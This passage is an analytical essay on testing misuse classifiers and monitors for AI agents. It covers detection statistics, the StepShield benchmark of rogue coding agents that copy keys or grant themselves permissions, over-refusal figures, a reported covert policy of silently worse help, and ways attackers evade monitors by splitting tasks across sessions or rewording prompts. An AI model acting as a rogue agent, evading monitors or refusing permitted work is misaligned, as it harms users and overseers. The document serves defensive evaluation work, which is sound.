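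The formula also works backwards. To catch 90% of runs by the fifth harmful step, the classifier would need p = 1 − 0.1^(1/5), or about 37%. At p = 0.1, the first catch comes on average at the tenth harmful step. (False alarms compound over a legitimate run in the same way.)

All of this assumes that the classifier detects each step independently. If it recognises either every step of a run or none of them, the chance of catching the run stays at 10% however long the run is.

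### Why steps succeed or fail together

Real runs probably fall between these extremes. The steps of one run share a user, a cover story, a language and often a tool. A cover story that gets past the classifier at step 3 will usually get past it at step 4 too, especially if much of the classifier's input is the same at both steps. An average detection rate of 10% per step can therefore come from a few runs in which the classifier flags nearly every step and many in which it flags none.

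For two steps, there is an exact formula in a paper on chains of decisions, Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. Li uses it for errors, but it holds for any two events, including catches:

P(at least one catch) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If both probabilities are 0.1, the chance of at least one catch is 19% when ρ = 0, 14.5% when ρ = 0.5, and 10% when ρ = 1. Li also proves a result for longer chains. If the events are "associated", a stricter condition than a positive correlation between each pair, the chance of at least one is never higher than under independence. So for associated catches, 1 − (1 − p)^n is a ceiling.

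To see how far below the ceiling a longer run might fall, a tester can use a simple model in which every run has its own detection probability, drawn from a beta distribution with average p. The chance of missing all n steps is then the product of (b + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to n − 1, with a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. For p = 0.1 this gives:

| Correlation between steps | Caught by the fifth harmful step | Caught by the twentieth |
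|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.3 roughly halves the figure for 20 steps. The model is only a guide, because correlations between pairs don't determine what happens over three or more steps. Li constructs two cases in which three events each have a probability of 50% and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. The chance of at least one event is 73% in one case and 96% in the other, compared with 87.5% if the events were independent.

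### Estimating the correlation

A tester with labelled runs can measure all this directly:

1. Score every harmful step of every run, without stopping at the first flag.
2. Choose two harmful steps per run, such as the first and second, and count how often the classifier caught each one and both. Suppose there are 200 runs, and it caught 10% at each step and both steps in eight runs, or 4%. Then ρ = (0.04 − 0.1 × 0.1)/0.09, or about 0.33.
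3. Pair the first step of each run with the second step of a different run, chosen at random. The correlation should drop to about zero. If it doesn't, the test procedure may be creating it.
4. Plot the share of runs with at least one catch by the kth harmful step, next to 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is much the same at each step, the gap between the curves is the cost of the correlation, with no model needed.

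Li ran a version of this comparison with six open language models and two datasets of network traffic. Each model first sorted the traffic into broad categories and then named the variant of attack. Errors at the two stages were almost unrelated on one dataset. On the other dataset, their correlation averaged 0.51 whether the same model or different models did the two stages, because some traffic was hard for every model. The correlation fell to 0.01 after shuffling.

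If the same holds for misuse, a second model added as a checker will be less independent of the first than a developer might hope. I consider this tentative because Li fine-tuned all six models on the same labelled data, which may have led them to miss the same cases.

An earlier design of the experiment produced an average correlation of 0.78, but only because the second label was the first one renamed in all 20,958 samples. A tester can make the same mistake by copying the whole run's verdict onto each of its steps.

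### Combining scores over a run

A classifier that scores each step also needs a rule for turning the scores so far into a decision. In the first of three invented runs, every step scores 0.1 except step 3, which is blatantly harmful and scores 0.9. In the second, a user has split a harmful project into steps that each score 0.4. The third is a legitimate run of 60 steps, each scoring 0.1.

| Rule | Blatant step | Split project | Legitimate run |
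|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score reaches 0.8 | Flag at step 3 | No flag | No flag |
| Running sum reaches 2 | Flag at step 12 | Flag at step 5 | False alarm at step 20 |
| Running sum minus 0.2 per step, never below zero, reaches 0.65 | Flag at step 3 | Flag at step 4 | No flag |

The maximum step score responds immediately to a single bad step but doesn't add up weak evidence across steps. Like Google's highest-score probe, it tends to raise more false alarms as runs get longer. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used the maximum in a monitor for agents that fail without raising an error, and found that it was not the best rule on most of their datasets. Failure is a different target from misuse, so the ranking may not carry over, but the result is a reason not to use the maximum by default.

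A plain running sum grows with the length of the run. *SeekJudge* (2026), a method for scoring agents in training, averages the step scores to avoid rewarding agents for taking more steps. Averaging works poorly for detecting misuse, as Google's averaging probe showed on long prompts. Subtracting an allowance at each step, a standard technique in industrial quality control, works better in the example, but I chose the example's numbers to produce that result. A real developer would have to tune the allowance on separate data.

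When a monitor sums its step scores, it is especially likely to use run length as a shortcut. In Naagarajan and Streif's main test, the number of steps alone separated failed from successful runs with an AUC of 0.716, compared with 0.787 for their detector based on internal activations. The AUC for step count was 0.769 on airline tasks but only 0.585 on retail tasks, so a monitor that relied on it could look good in one product and poor in another.

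In the third approach, the classifier re-reads the whole run so far at every step. It can then recognise a harmful project from pieces that each deserve a low score. The flag may still come late, because the pieces have to accumulate before the pattern is visible.

Re-reading also takes a lot of compute. For a run of 60 steps with 1,000 tokens each, reading each step once takes 60,000 tokens, while re-reading everything so far at every step takes 1.83 million, about 30 times as many. Re-reading only at every tenth step takes 210,000, but up to nine steps can pass between readings. Storing intermediate results, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, avoids much of the repeated work without leaving those gaps.

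### StepShield's paired runs

StepShield, a benchmark from January 2026, tests whether a monitor reacts at the right moment. It contains 9,429 runs by coding agents, including 639 pairs in which a clean run and a rogue run share a task. In the rogue runs, the agent starts on legitimate work and then does something unauthorised, such as copying access keys to an outside address or giving itself extra permissions.

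The StepShield team collected 127 incident patterns from their own experience with deployed agents, security databases and published incident reports. A language model then wrote the runs, each 3 to 20 steps long. For each rogue run, the prompt specified the violation and the step where the agent should diverge from its task.

Annotators labelled the first unambiguously malicious step as the divergence and marked ambiguous steps as benign. Their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). Under this rule, however, a monitor that correctly reacts to an ambiguous warning sign counts as premature.

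The main timing measure is the early intervention rate:

EIR = rogue runs first flagged within k steps after the divergence / all rogue runs flagged.

The usual window is k = 3. EIR's denominator leaves out missed runs, so multiplying EIR by recall gives the share of all rogue runs that the monitor flags within the window. StepShield also measures the tokens saved by stopping a run early, which is more useful for estimating costs than for judging safety.

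The table shows results on 216 held-out runs. The published counts imply that half of them were rogue.

| Detector | Rogue runs flagged | EIR | Share of all rogue runs flagged within the window | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed rules | 86% | 0.23 | 20% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with a prompt | 95% | 0.89 | 85% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 with a prompt | 93% | 0.93 | 86% | 5.6% |
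| o4-mini with a prompt | 88% | 0.97 | 85% | 0.9% |

The fixed rules show why recall per trajectory is not enough. They flagged 86% of rogue runs but also 78% of clean ones. Over three quarters of their alerts were on harmless code, before the agent had diverged. Alerting at random moments would have given an EIR of 0.24.

Comparing a monitor with a rule that ignores the content is good practice for any timing test. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always named the last step as decisive was right in 67% to 96% of runs. On failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. A tester whose test cases nearly all put the harmful step at the end should expect such a rule to score well without detecting anything.

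The three language models did far better than the fixed rules and differed from one another by only a handful of runs. o4-mini has the highest EIR even though it missed the most rogue runs of the three. StepShield concludes that no existing method combines high recall, few false alarms and good timing. Opus 4 comes close enough that this conclusion depends on how strict the criteria are, though flagging one clean run in eighteen would be hard to accept in a coding product.

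The results were quite different on the paired runs, which the team also used for development. On those runs, GPT-4.1-mini had an EIR of 0.59 and flagged 36.4% of clean runs, while the fixed rules had an EIR of 0.26 and flagged 18.6%. The team explains that the clean runs came from the same templates it had used to develop the rules, which made them unusually easy for the rules and hard for the language model. Absolute figures from either set are therefore unreliable for predicting performance in a product.

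Three comparisons on the paired set are still informative:

- A cascade that sent only uncertain steps to the language model cut costs by about 74% but had an EIR of 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the language model alone.
- The language model's EIR fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20 steps. Many real agent runs are much longer.
- With a window of one step its EIR was 0.34, and with a window of ten steps it was 0.91.

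The last comparison shows EIR's main weakness as a measure of prevention. An agent can copy a set of keys in one step, so a flag three steps later counts as early even though the keys have already been copied. The last preventable step, which Gu and colleagues use, is a better cutoff, but someone has to label it for each run.

Three security engineers also read 100 rogue runs step by step, and their consensus had an EIR of 0.92. Since all 100 runs were rogue, this doesn't show how often the engineers would have interrupted clean ones.

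StepShield's rogue agents are only a partial proxy for misuse. Their users are honest, so a classifier that judges the user's intent would have nothing to detect. When a user directs the misuse, the agent may never diverge from its instructions, because the harm can begin with the first one. The results are still relevant to classifiers that recognise harmful actions regardless of who wanted them, but they provide little evidence about detecting a harmful project that a user has split into innocent-looking requests.

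### What truncated context changes

Many monitors see only part of the run. *StopLoss* (2026) describes one that predicts whether an agent is about to fail. The monitor receives at most three recent steps, with each action cut to 700 characters and each result to 900. If the text is still too long, the software removes some from the middle.

That may be enough to recognise an agent going in circles. A misuse classifier with the same window would lose the original goal of a long project and could miss the harmful part of a long command. It could also raise more false alarms, because a system owner's permission at step 2 would be out of view by step 6.

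As with auto mode, more context doesn't always help. On StepShield's paired runs, the language model's EIR was 0.52 when it read only the current step and 0.59 when it also read the previous five. With the full history, EIR was 0.60 in one version of the paper and 0.55 in another. The second version attributes the drop to irrelevant early steps diluting the signal. That is plausible, but two conflicting results are a weak basis for choosing how many steps to include. The runs also have at most 20 steps, so they don't test cases where the crucial step is a hundred steps back.

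A tester can measure the effect of truncation by scoring every run twice, once with the exact text that the production classifier would receive and once with the full record. The tester can then count the runs that the classifier misses because of truncation and the runs that it catches only because of truncation. Publishing only the full-record results would not show how well the classifier works for customers, because the system they use truncates the text.

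### What a guarantee over a chain covers

Some methods give a statistical guarantee for each decision. Li uses conformal prediction to study what such guarantees imply for a whole chain. In this method, the classifier returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Labelled calibration cases determine how confident it must be in a label to include it. The method guarantees that the set omits the true label in at most a chosen share α of cases.

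For a chain of K decisions, the chance that at least one goes wrong is no more than the sum of the individual limits:

P(at least one error) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K.

This holds whatever the correlation between the steps, but it requires a strict limit on each step. With twenty steps, a limit of 1% per step gives a limit of 20% for the run, and guaranteeing 10% would require a limit of 0.5% per step.

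In Li's two-stage experiments, each stage had an error limit of 5%, so the limit for the chain was 10%. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, errors occurred in 7.3% of chains on average, but one combination reached 10.6%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn, so the one system a developer deploys can exceed the limit.

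A large enough audit of the deployed system can give a limit for that system. With 397 test cases on one dataset and 109 on the other, the limits Li could certify averaged 12.4%, worse than the 10% available without an audit. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, the average fell to 8.6%. When Li instead combined separate limits for each stage and for their shared errors, the average was 9.9%, because the uncertainty in each limit adds up.

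Testers should audit a misuse classifier on the outcome of the whole run, by counting how many harmful runs got past the last preventable step without a block. If that happened in 10 of 200 independent runs, the observed failure rate is 5%, and the exact upper limit at 95% confidence is a little over 8%. This calculation doesn't require estimating the correlation between steps.

Li's guarantee covers a different event, because a chain counts as failed if any decision in it is wrong. A misuse classifier can miss four harmful steps and still protect the victim by catching the fifth in time. It can also judge 59 of 60 steps correctly but miss the only one that mattered. The experiments involve only two classifications of the same network traffic, whereas an agent may take dozens of successive actions.

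The guarantee also requires calibration cases and later cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means they could have come from the same source in any order. Li tested what happens when they aren't by moving the first-stage classifiers from one dataset to the other. The error rate for the label sets rose to 100% in all 12 tests, including one in which the model's top label was still right 78% of the time. Misuse is likely to break the exchangeability assumption too, because people change their behaviour when a classifier blocks them.

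The classifiers in Li's tests returned an empty set of labels for 96% to 100% of cases, a problem an operator could notice without knowing any true labels. A misuse classifier that returns only a score gives no equivalent warning, so an operator may mistake a run of low scores for a day with little misuse.

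## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Whether a score counts as low depends on the threshold. To choose one, a developer runs the classifier on labelled harmful and legitimate cases and calculates recall and the false-positive rate at many thresholds. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate gives a curve, and each point on it corresponds to a threshold the developer could use. The invented example below applies four thresholds to 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are misuse.

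| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Misuse missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | 1% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 0.70 | 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 5,000 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.01% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.001% | 50 | 100 |

Recall is almost meaningless without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because the developer could advertise 99% recall by choosing the lowest threshold, or 100% by blocking everything. Both rates also need the same unit. A long task gives the classifier many chances to catch misuse and just as many to interrupt honest work, so reporting recall per task but false alarms per exchange makes the classifier look better than it is.

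One way to choose is to minimise

cost = c_M × misuse missed + c_F × false alarms,

where c_M is the cost of a miss and c_F the cost of a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best of the four thresholds is 0.70. If it is as bad as 100,000, the best is 0.50. Anthropic reasoned along these lines when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

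Nobody can quantify these harms precisely, so it helps to compare how many more cases of misuse and false alarms each change produces. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 catches 15 more cases of misuse but adds 4,000 false alarms, or about 270 per additional case. Lowering it again to 0.50 catches four more cases but adds another 95,000 false alarms, or about 24,000 per additional case.

Combined scores can hide this. *RefusalBench* (2026), a comparison of how 19 models respond to biological research prompts, argues that refusal rates alone misrank models. It uses Youden's J, which for a classifier is recall minus the false-positive rate. A model that refuses everything scores zero, but J gives both rates equal weight however rare misuse is. In the table, J is higher at a threshold of 0.50 (0.98) than at 0.70 (0.95), even though the lower threshold produces twenty times as many false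 alarms.

### When almost every flag is wrong

At a threshold of 0.70, misuse is 1 exchange in 100,000, recall is 95% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%. The share of correct flags is

95 / (95 + 5,000) = 1.9%.

About 2% of flags are correct, with 53 false alarms for every real case. Perfect recall would barely change that. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

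Such a classifier can still be worth running if a flag has mild consequences, but suspending accounts automatically on a single flag would mostly punish honest people. If people reviewed each flag instead, at five minutes per flag, they would spend about 425 hours to find the 95 real cases.

A tester needs about 6,000 independent legitimate exchanges with no false alarms to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05%. A few hundred benign twins are too few for this. They are also designed to be harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so their false-alarm rate should be reported separately.

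The false alarm rate can depend heavily on which harmless prompts are tested. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), adding a prompt that primes the model to refuse led it to refuse 39% of 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones, and 86% of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a public benchmark for excessive refusals. With a guard model or an activation probe, 26% of the matched prompts went unanswered, though the unprotected model already refused 8%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) likewise found that defences were more cautious on safe questions containing sensitive words than on ordinary user queries.

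### False alarms over a long task

False alarms add up over a legitimate task just as catches do over a harmful one. At a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of 200 exchanges is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^200, or 9.5%, if the errors are independent. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a rate of about 0.005% per exchange.

The same arithmetic applies to rates per session. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that this figure means something different for an eight-hour agent job than for a short chat. If a typical session had ten exchanges and a 5% chance of a trigger, and triggers were independent, a task of 200 exchanges would have a 64% chance of at least one.

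False alarms within a conversation usually aren't independent, because flagged text stays in the conversation and makes another false alarm more likely. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers using Claude could have a simple follow-up message rejected because of something earlier in the conversation, and then had to restart the session. The problem can also carry over between sessions. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks on Opus 5 also read stored memory, so a security engineer's saved notes could trigger false alarms in unrelated work.

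False alarms also cluster by profession. In this invented example, security researchers account for 1% of exchanges:

| Group | False-positive rate per exchange | 200-exchange tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Security researchers | 4% | Almost all |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 2% |
| Estimate from the average rate | 0.05% | 9.5% |

The average makes the product look worse than it is for most people and far better than it is for the researchers. If both groups run tasks in proportion to their exchanges, the true overall share of interrupted tasks is about 3%. Developers should therefore report false alarms by field and by user. Testers should sample many users, because 6,000 exchanges from 30 people are not 6,000 independent cases.

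### What the 0.05% refusal rate measured

The 0.05% rate in these examples matches the one Cunningham and colleagues reported for the probe-and-ensemble system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They measured it in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a classifier normally scores live traffic without acting on the result. The figure is the share of all queries flagged, correctly or not, which is almost the same as the false-positive rate if misuse is as rare as 1 in 100,000.

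It does not carry over to security work because the classifier's policy covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A hacking classifier has to separate requests that resemble each other more closely.

Biology falls within the policy, but biologists' queries are only a small part of the traffic used to calculate the average flag rate. If research biology made up 0.1% of queries and received half of the flags, the classifier would flag 25% of biologists' queries, and the average would still be 0.05%. The classifiers on Fable 5 also had a much broader biology policy at launch, so even biologists' flag rate on Sonnet 4.5 would not predict their rate on Fable 5.

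For their laboratory comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how many attacks got through. Equal refusal rates make the comparison fair, but the same threshold may produce a very different refusal rate on a security company's traffic.

### Security researchers and Fable 5

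Complaints about Anthropic's cyber classifiers began before Fable 5. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in a programmer's work. Claude Code returned an error about "violative cyber content".

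In June, the security researcher Katie Moussouris described the test behind the export controls on Fable 5 (Willison, 2026). By her account, researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused when asked to "review the code for security issues". The researchers then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the patches. Willison agrees with Moussouris that the restriction is absurd, since security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

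Other complaints are harder to assess. SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner who said that Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often in testing. Routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued vulnerability, often triggered them. Anthropic's launch announcement gives 5% as an upper limit on the share of sessions that trigger the safeguards, correctly or not. The practitioner's experience is compatible with that limit because triggers would be concentrated in security prompts.

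Anthropic's launch announcement acknowledged that the safeguards would catch harmless requests. Silicon Canals quotes a post on X by Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". On 30 June, Anthropic said it had given Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model.

The safety margin makes "false alarm" ambiguous. Under the policy at the time, blocking a request to find vulnerabilities was correct, but a defender checking her own code would reasonably call that block a false alarm. Testers should separate legitimate requests that the policy allows from those it requires the classifier to block. Better training can reduce mistakes on allowed requests, but only a policy change can help users whose legitimate work is prohibited.

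Published improvements often combine the two. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity in one passage and about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session in another. These measures differ because some interventions are correct. Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to now allowing vulnerability discovery. Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit generation still go to an Opus model, so a penetration tester may notice little difference.

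Users can report a false alarm only if they know about it. At launch, according to Silicon Canals, Fable 5 silently gave worse help when it detected work on frontier AI development. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune the next day that Anthropic had walked back the covert policy.

### What refusal studies add

Several studies from 2026 have counted refusals in security work, though they measured the models' own refusals, not those of separate classifiers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned defensive competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for a safety-focused one. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. If those two rates cover all the conversations, only about one refusal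 in eight involved such words, so removing this sensitivity would leave most of the refusals in place.

A misleading cue can cause both false alarms and misses. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, gave eight models hacking tasks on deliberately vulnerable toy websites. When a toy site appeared under a real web address, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every task, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85%. The researchers then blended the same vulnerabilities into pages of real websites. On these pages, neither Claude model refused any tasks, GPT-5.2 refused 62%, and GPT-5.1 Codex refused 21%. The other four models refused at most 5%.

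Agents investigated their target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs in the realistic setting. Some of the refusals on toy sites were arguably sensible, since the addresses belonged to sectors such as healthcare and government and the agents hadn't checked what the sites contained. But a classifier that relied on the address would make the same mistakes. Testers can detect this by running each legitimate task under both a local address and a realistic one.

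In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by its technical content instead of its topic or stated intent. They weigh how much the request contributes to an attack, its risk, its technical complexity, its benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users would make it. The last factor accounts for the base rate. If defenders make a request 1,000 times for each time an attacker does, blocking it is justified only when the one attack would be very harmful.

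### Softer responses and handovers

A developer can use one threshold for review and a higher one for blocking. With the invented figures, blocking above 0.99 and reviewing scores from 0.70 to 0.99 would block 50 cases of misuse and only 100 legitimate exchanges. Reviewers would receive another 4,945 flags, including 45 cases of misuse. Those 45 go through unless the software holds the flagged exchanges until someone reviews them. Asking the user to confirm an action takes less work than review, but a malicious user will confirm it.

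A handover to a weaker model lets the work continue at lower quality. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of agent tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks, roughly three times the 5% ceiling Anthropic gave for sessions. The drop in quality is less certain, because the diverted tasks may have been harder.

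### Work left half done

A false alarm in a chat deprives the user of an answer, but one that stops an agent may interrupt it after it has already changed something. Suppose an agent is updating the login software on six servers. It takes all six offline, updates three, and then opens a security notice that triggers a block. Nobody can log in, and only three servers have the new version. The unfinished update may do more damage than leaving the old software in place.

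Benchmarks give some idea of how much false alarms disrupt work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a score of zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. In an outside test after Fable 5's return, described on the blog Rentier Digital, the system rerouted 9 of 12 debugging tasks to Opus 4.8 partway through. The benchmark scored all nine as zero, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. That fall overstates the loss to a user, since Opus may have finished the work. The test is also small. If the 12 tasks were independent, the true share rerouted could be anywhere from 43% to 95%. The scoring must also involve something the blog doesn't explain, because if the tasks had equal weight, nine zeros would limit the average to 25, below the reported 25.9.

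Late intervention is also a problem in harmful runs. *CyberDualEval* (2026) saves and tests whatever a model has produced before it refuses a phase of a security task, and some of the saved exploits work. A tester should likewise save and test what an agent produced before a classifier blocked it, because the user may already have a working attack from a run recorded as "blocked".

To reduce damage from false alarms, the software running the agent can save checkpoints, undo incomplete changes, or pass the full state of the job to a human. It could also delay a block until the agent reaches a safe stopping point, but only if the remaining steps can't cause the suspected harm. A tester can measure the benefit by interrupting legitimate runs at different steps and counting how many leave a system broken.

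### Verified access and appeals

Verified access helps the people who face the most false alarms by giving approved professionals a less restrictive classifier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers as of October. Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access, and need a paid plan. Members must meet security requirements, and by default Anthropic retains their data to monitor for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends the programme to the newer model of that name. OpenAI offers vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer refusals, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

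Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email published by a recipient, lists ransomware development and mass data exfiltration among the activities that remain blocked after approval. Access normally covers only the organisation's own code and systems, so a consultant who tests clients' systems needs separate approval. Anthropic may turn down organisations it can't verify or that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

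These limits matter because the average false alarm rate can improve without helping people who lack verified access. If half of the researchers' traffic in the earlier example moved to verified access with no false alarms, the average rate for the remaining traffic would fall from 0.05% to 0.03%. But the unverified researchers would still face a false alarm in almost every long task.

Someone who thinks a block was wrong can use Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form to apply for adjusted safeguards under the verification programme, but this is not a review of the particular block. The form also may not help people who use Claude through another company's product. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security apps reports that most prompts to Opus 4.8 were blocked. Anthropic referred the developer to Cursor, where staff replied that verification was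 still in progress and would go to enterprise teams first.

A proper appeal would let the user contest a specific block and have a human review the exchange. It would come too late for the interrupted task, but it would give the developer real, labelled false alarms for retraining. The developer would need to check these cases carefully, because attackers can appeal too. Appeals would also underrepresent honest users who had switched to another tool.

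## Detecting misuse spread over separate requests, sessions and accounts

A classifier that scores each request separately will miss a harmful project at any sensible threshold if every request in it deserves a low score. Suppose a choir is planning a surprise party for its conductor. One member asks a caterer about cake for forty, another asks the hall's manager when the conductor usually arrives, and a third orders a banner. The caterer, the manager and the shopkeeper each understand the request they received, but none of them could tell from it that there will be a party.

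Task splitting can hide a harmful project from a misuse classifier that evaluates one exchange at a time. The classifier can score each request correctly, because most people who send that request mean no harm, and still miss the project. Better training on single exchanges can't fix this, because only the combination of requests distinguishes the project from ordinary work. A classifier can use the history when all the requests are in one trajectory, but if the user spreads them over several sessions or accounts, no single record contains them all.

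### How weak evidence adds up

A monitor that remembers earlier requests can combine them with Bayes' rule:

odds after n requests = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where each r is the number of times more common that request is among people pursuing the harmful project than among everyone else. In this invented example, 1 user in 100,000 is pursuing the project, and each part has r = 5.

| Parts the monitor has linked | Probability that the user is pursuing the project |
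|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.6% |
| 7 | 44% |
| 8 | 80% |

One part is practically no evidence of misuse, but seven together would justify a careful look. If the user makes four requests from one account and three from another, and the monitor doesn't connect the accounts, neither account gets above 0.6%.

The multiplication assumes that legitimate users make these requests independently, and many don't. A security consultant testing a client's network may well make all seven in a week. If, among users who have made the first three requests, the last four are as common for consultants as for attackers, they add no evidence of an attack, and the probability that such a user is an attacker stays near 0.1%. A monitor that ignores this will mostly accumulate evidence against professionals.

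### Two campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators presented the work to Claude as routine technical requests, so the model carried out parts of an attack without the context that would have shown their purpose.

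Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over the following ten days as it identified them. The successful intrusions happened before the detection or during the investigation, so the safeguards did not prevent harm to those victims, though the bans may have protected some of the other targets.

The second case comes from Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations, had several AI agents divide the tasks, and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

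Splitting work among agents makes misuse harder to detect because each agent's trajectory contains only its own share. Passing a stolen password to another agent also makes detection harder, because the new session looks like an ordinary login unless the monitor can connect it to the earlier session in which the password was stolen.

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case in the report and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The nine-month window covers all the cases together, so it doesn't show how far this operation had progressed when Anthropic stopped it. A tester would want the dates of the first malicious request, the first flag and the last ban.

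The report also describes a different kind of misuse, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, who it says were copying Claude's capabilities. The traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is around 860 a day per account, which might not look unusual for a business customer. At the peak rate, 151 million exchanges would take about 50 days, so the copying lasted at least that long, even if Anthropic was closing accounts throughout.

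Recall can't be calculated from these cases, because they include only the misuse that Anthropic found. The same is true of a larger dataset of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic identified these accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations, and nobody knows how many similar accounts those methods missed.

### Monitors that keep state

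A monitor keeps state if it carries information from one exchange to the next. Developers can do this in several ways and can combine them in one system.

A running summary is a short text that a language model updates after each exchange or session, such as "has asked about three of the hall's entrances and when the building is empty". The classifier reads the summary along with the next request. This takes far less compute than re-reading all the earlier exchanges, but the classifier can't recover details the summary left out. The summarising model may also repeat the user's cover story as fact.

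A sequential score stores only a number, which each exchange moves up or down, as in the odds calculation. The system flags the user when the number crosses a threshold. Developers usually let old evidence fade so that long-standing customers don't build up high scores over the years. The rate of fading limits what the monitor can catch. If the weight of each piece of evidence halves every week and the parts arrive a week apart, seven parts with r = 5 never count for more than two fresh ones, so they raise the odds by a factor of at most 25. The example needs a factor of tens of thousands.

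Grouping by account combines sessions from one customer, or from several accounts that seem to belong to the same person because they share a payment method, a network address or a stolen password. If the system misses a link between accounts, requests from the same project stay in separate groups. If it wrongly links twenty colleagues who share an office network, their unrelated questions may resemble a project that none of them is pursuing.

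A second model can then read the grouped exchanges in full and assess whether they form a harmful project. It can detect, for example, that the output of one session became the input of another. Because this is another cascade, the second model can only find projects whose parts the earlier stage selected and grouped.

### What the experiments measured

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of harmful goals split into innocent-looking subtasks, including questions, image requests and agent tasks. Splitting the goals this way worked against GPT-4o in 87% of cases on average. The researchers then added a monitor that assesses all the subtasks so far each time a new one arrives. A small model with a carefully written prompt stopped 93% of the attacks, more than the reasoning model o3-mini did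 as the monitor, and it remained effective when unrelated tasks were mixed in.

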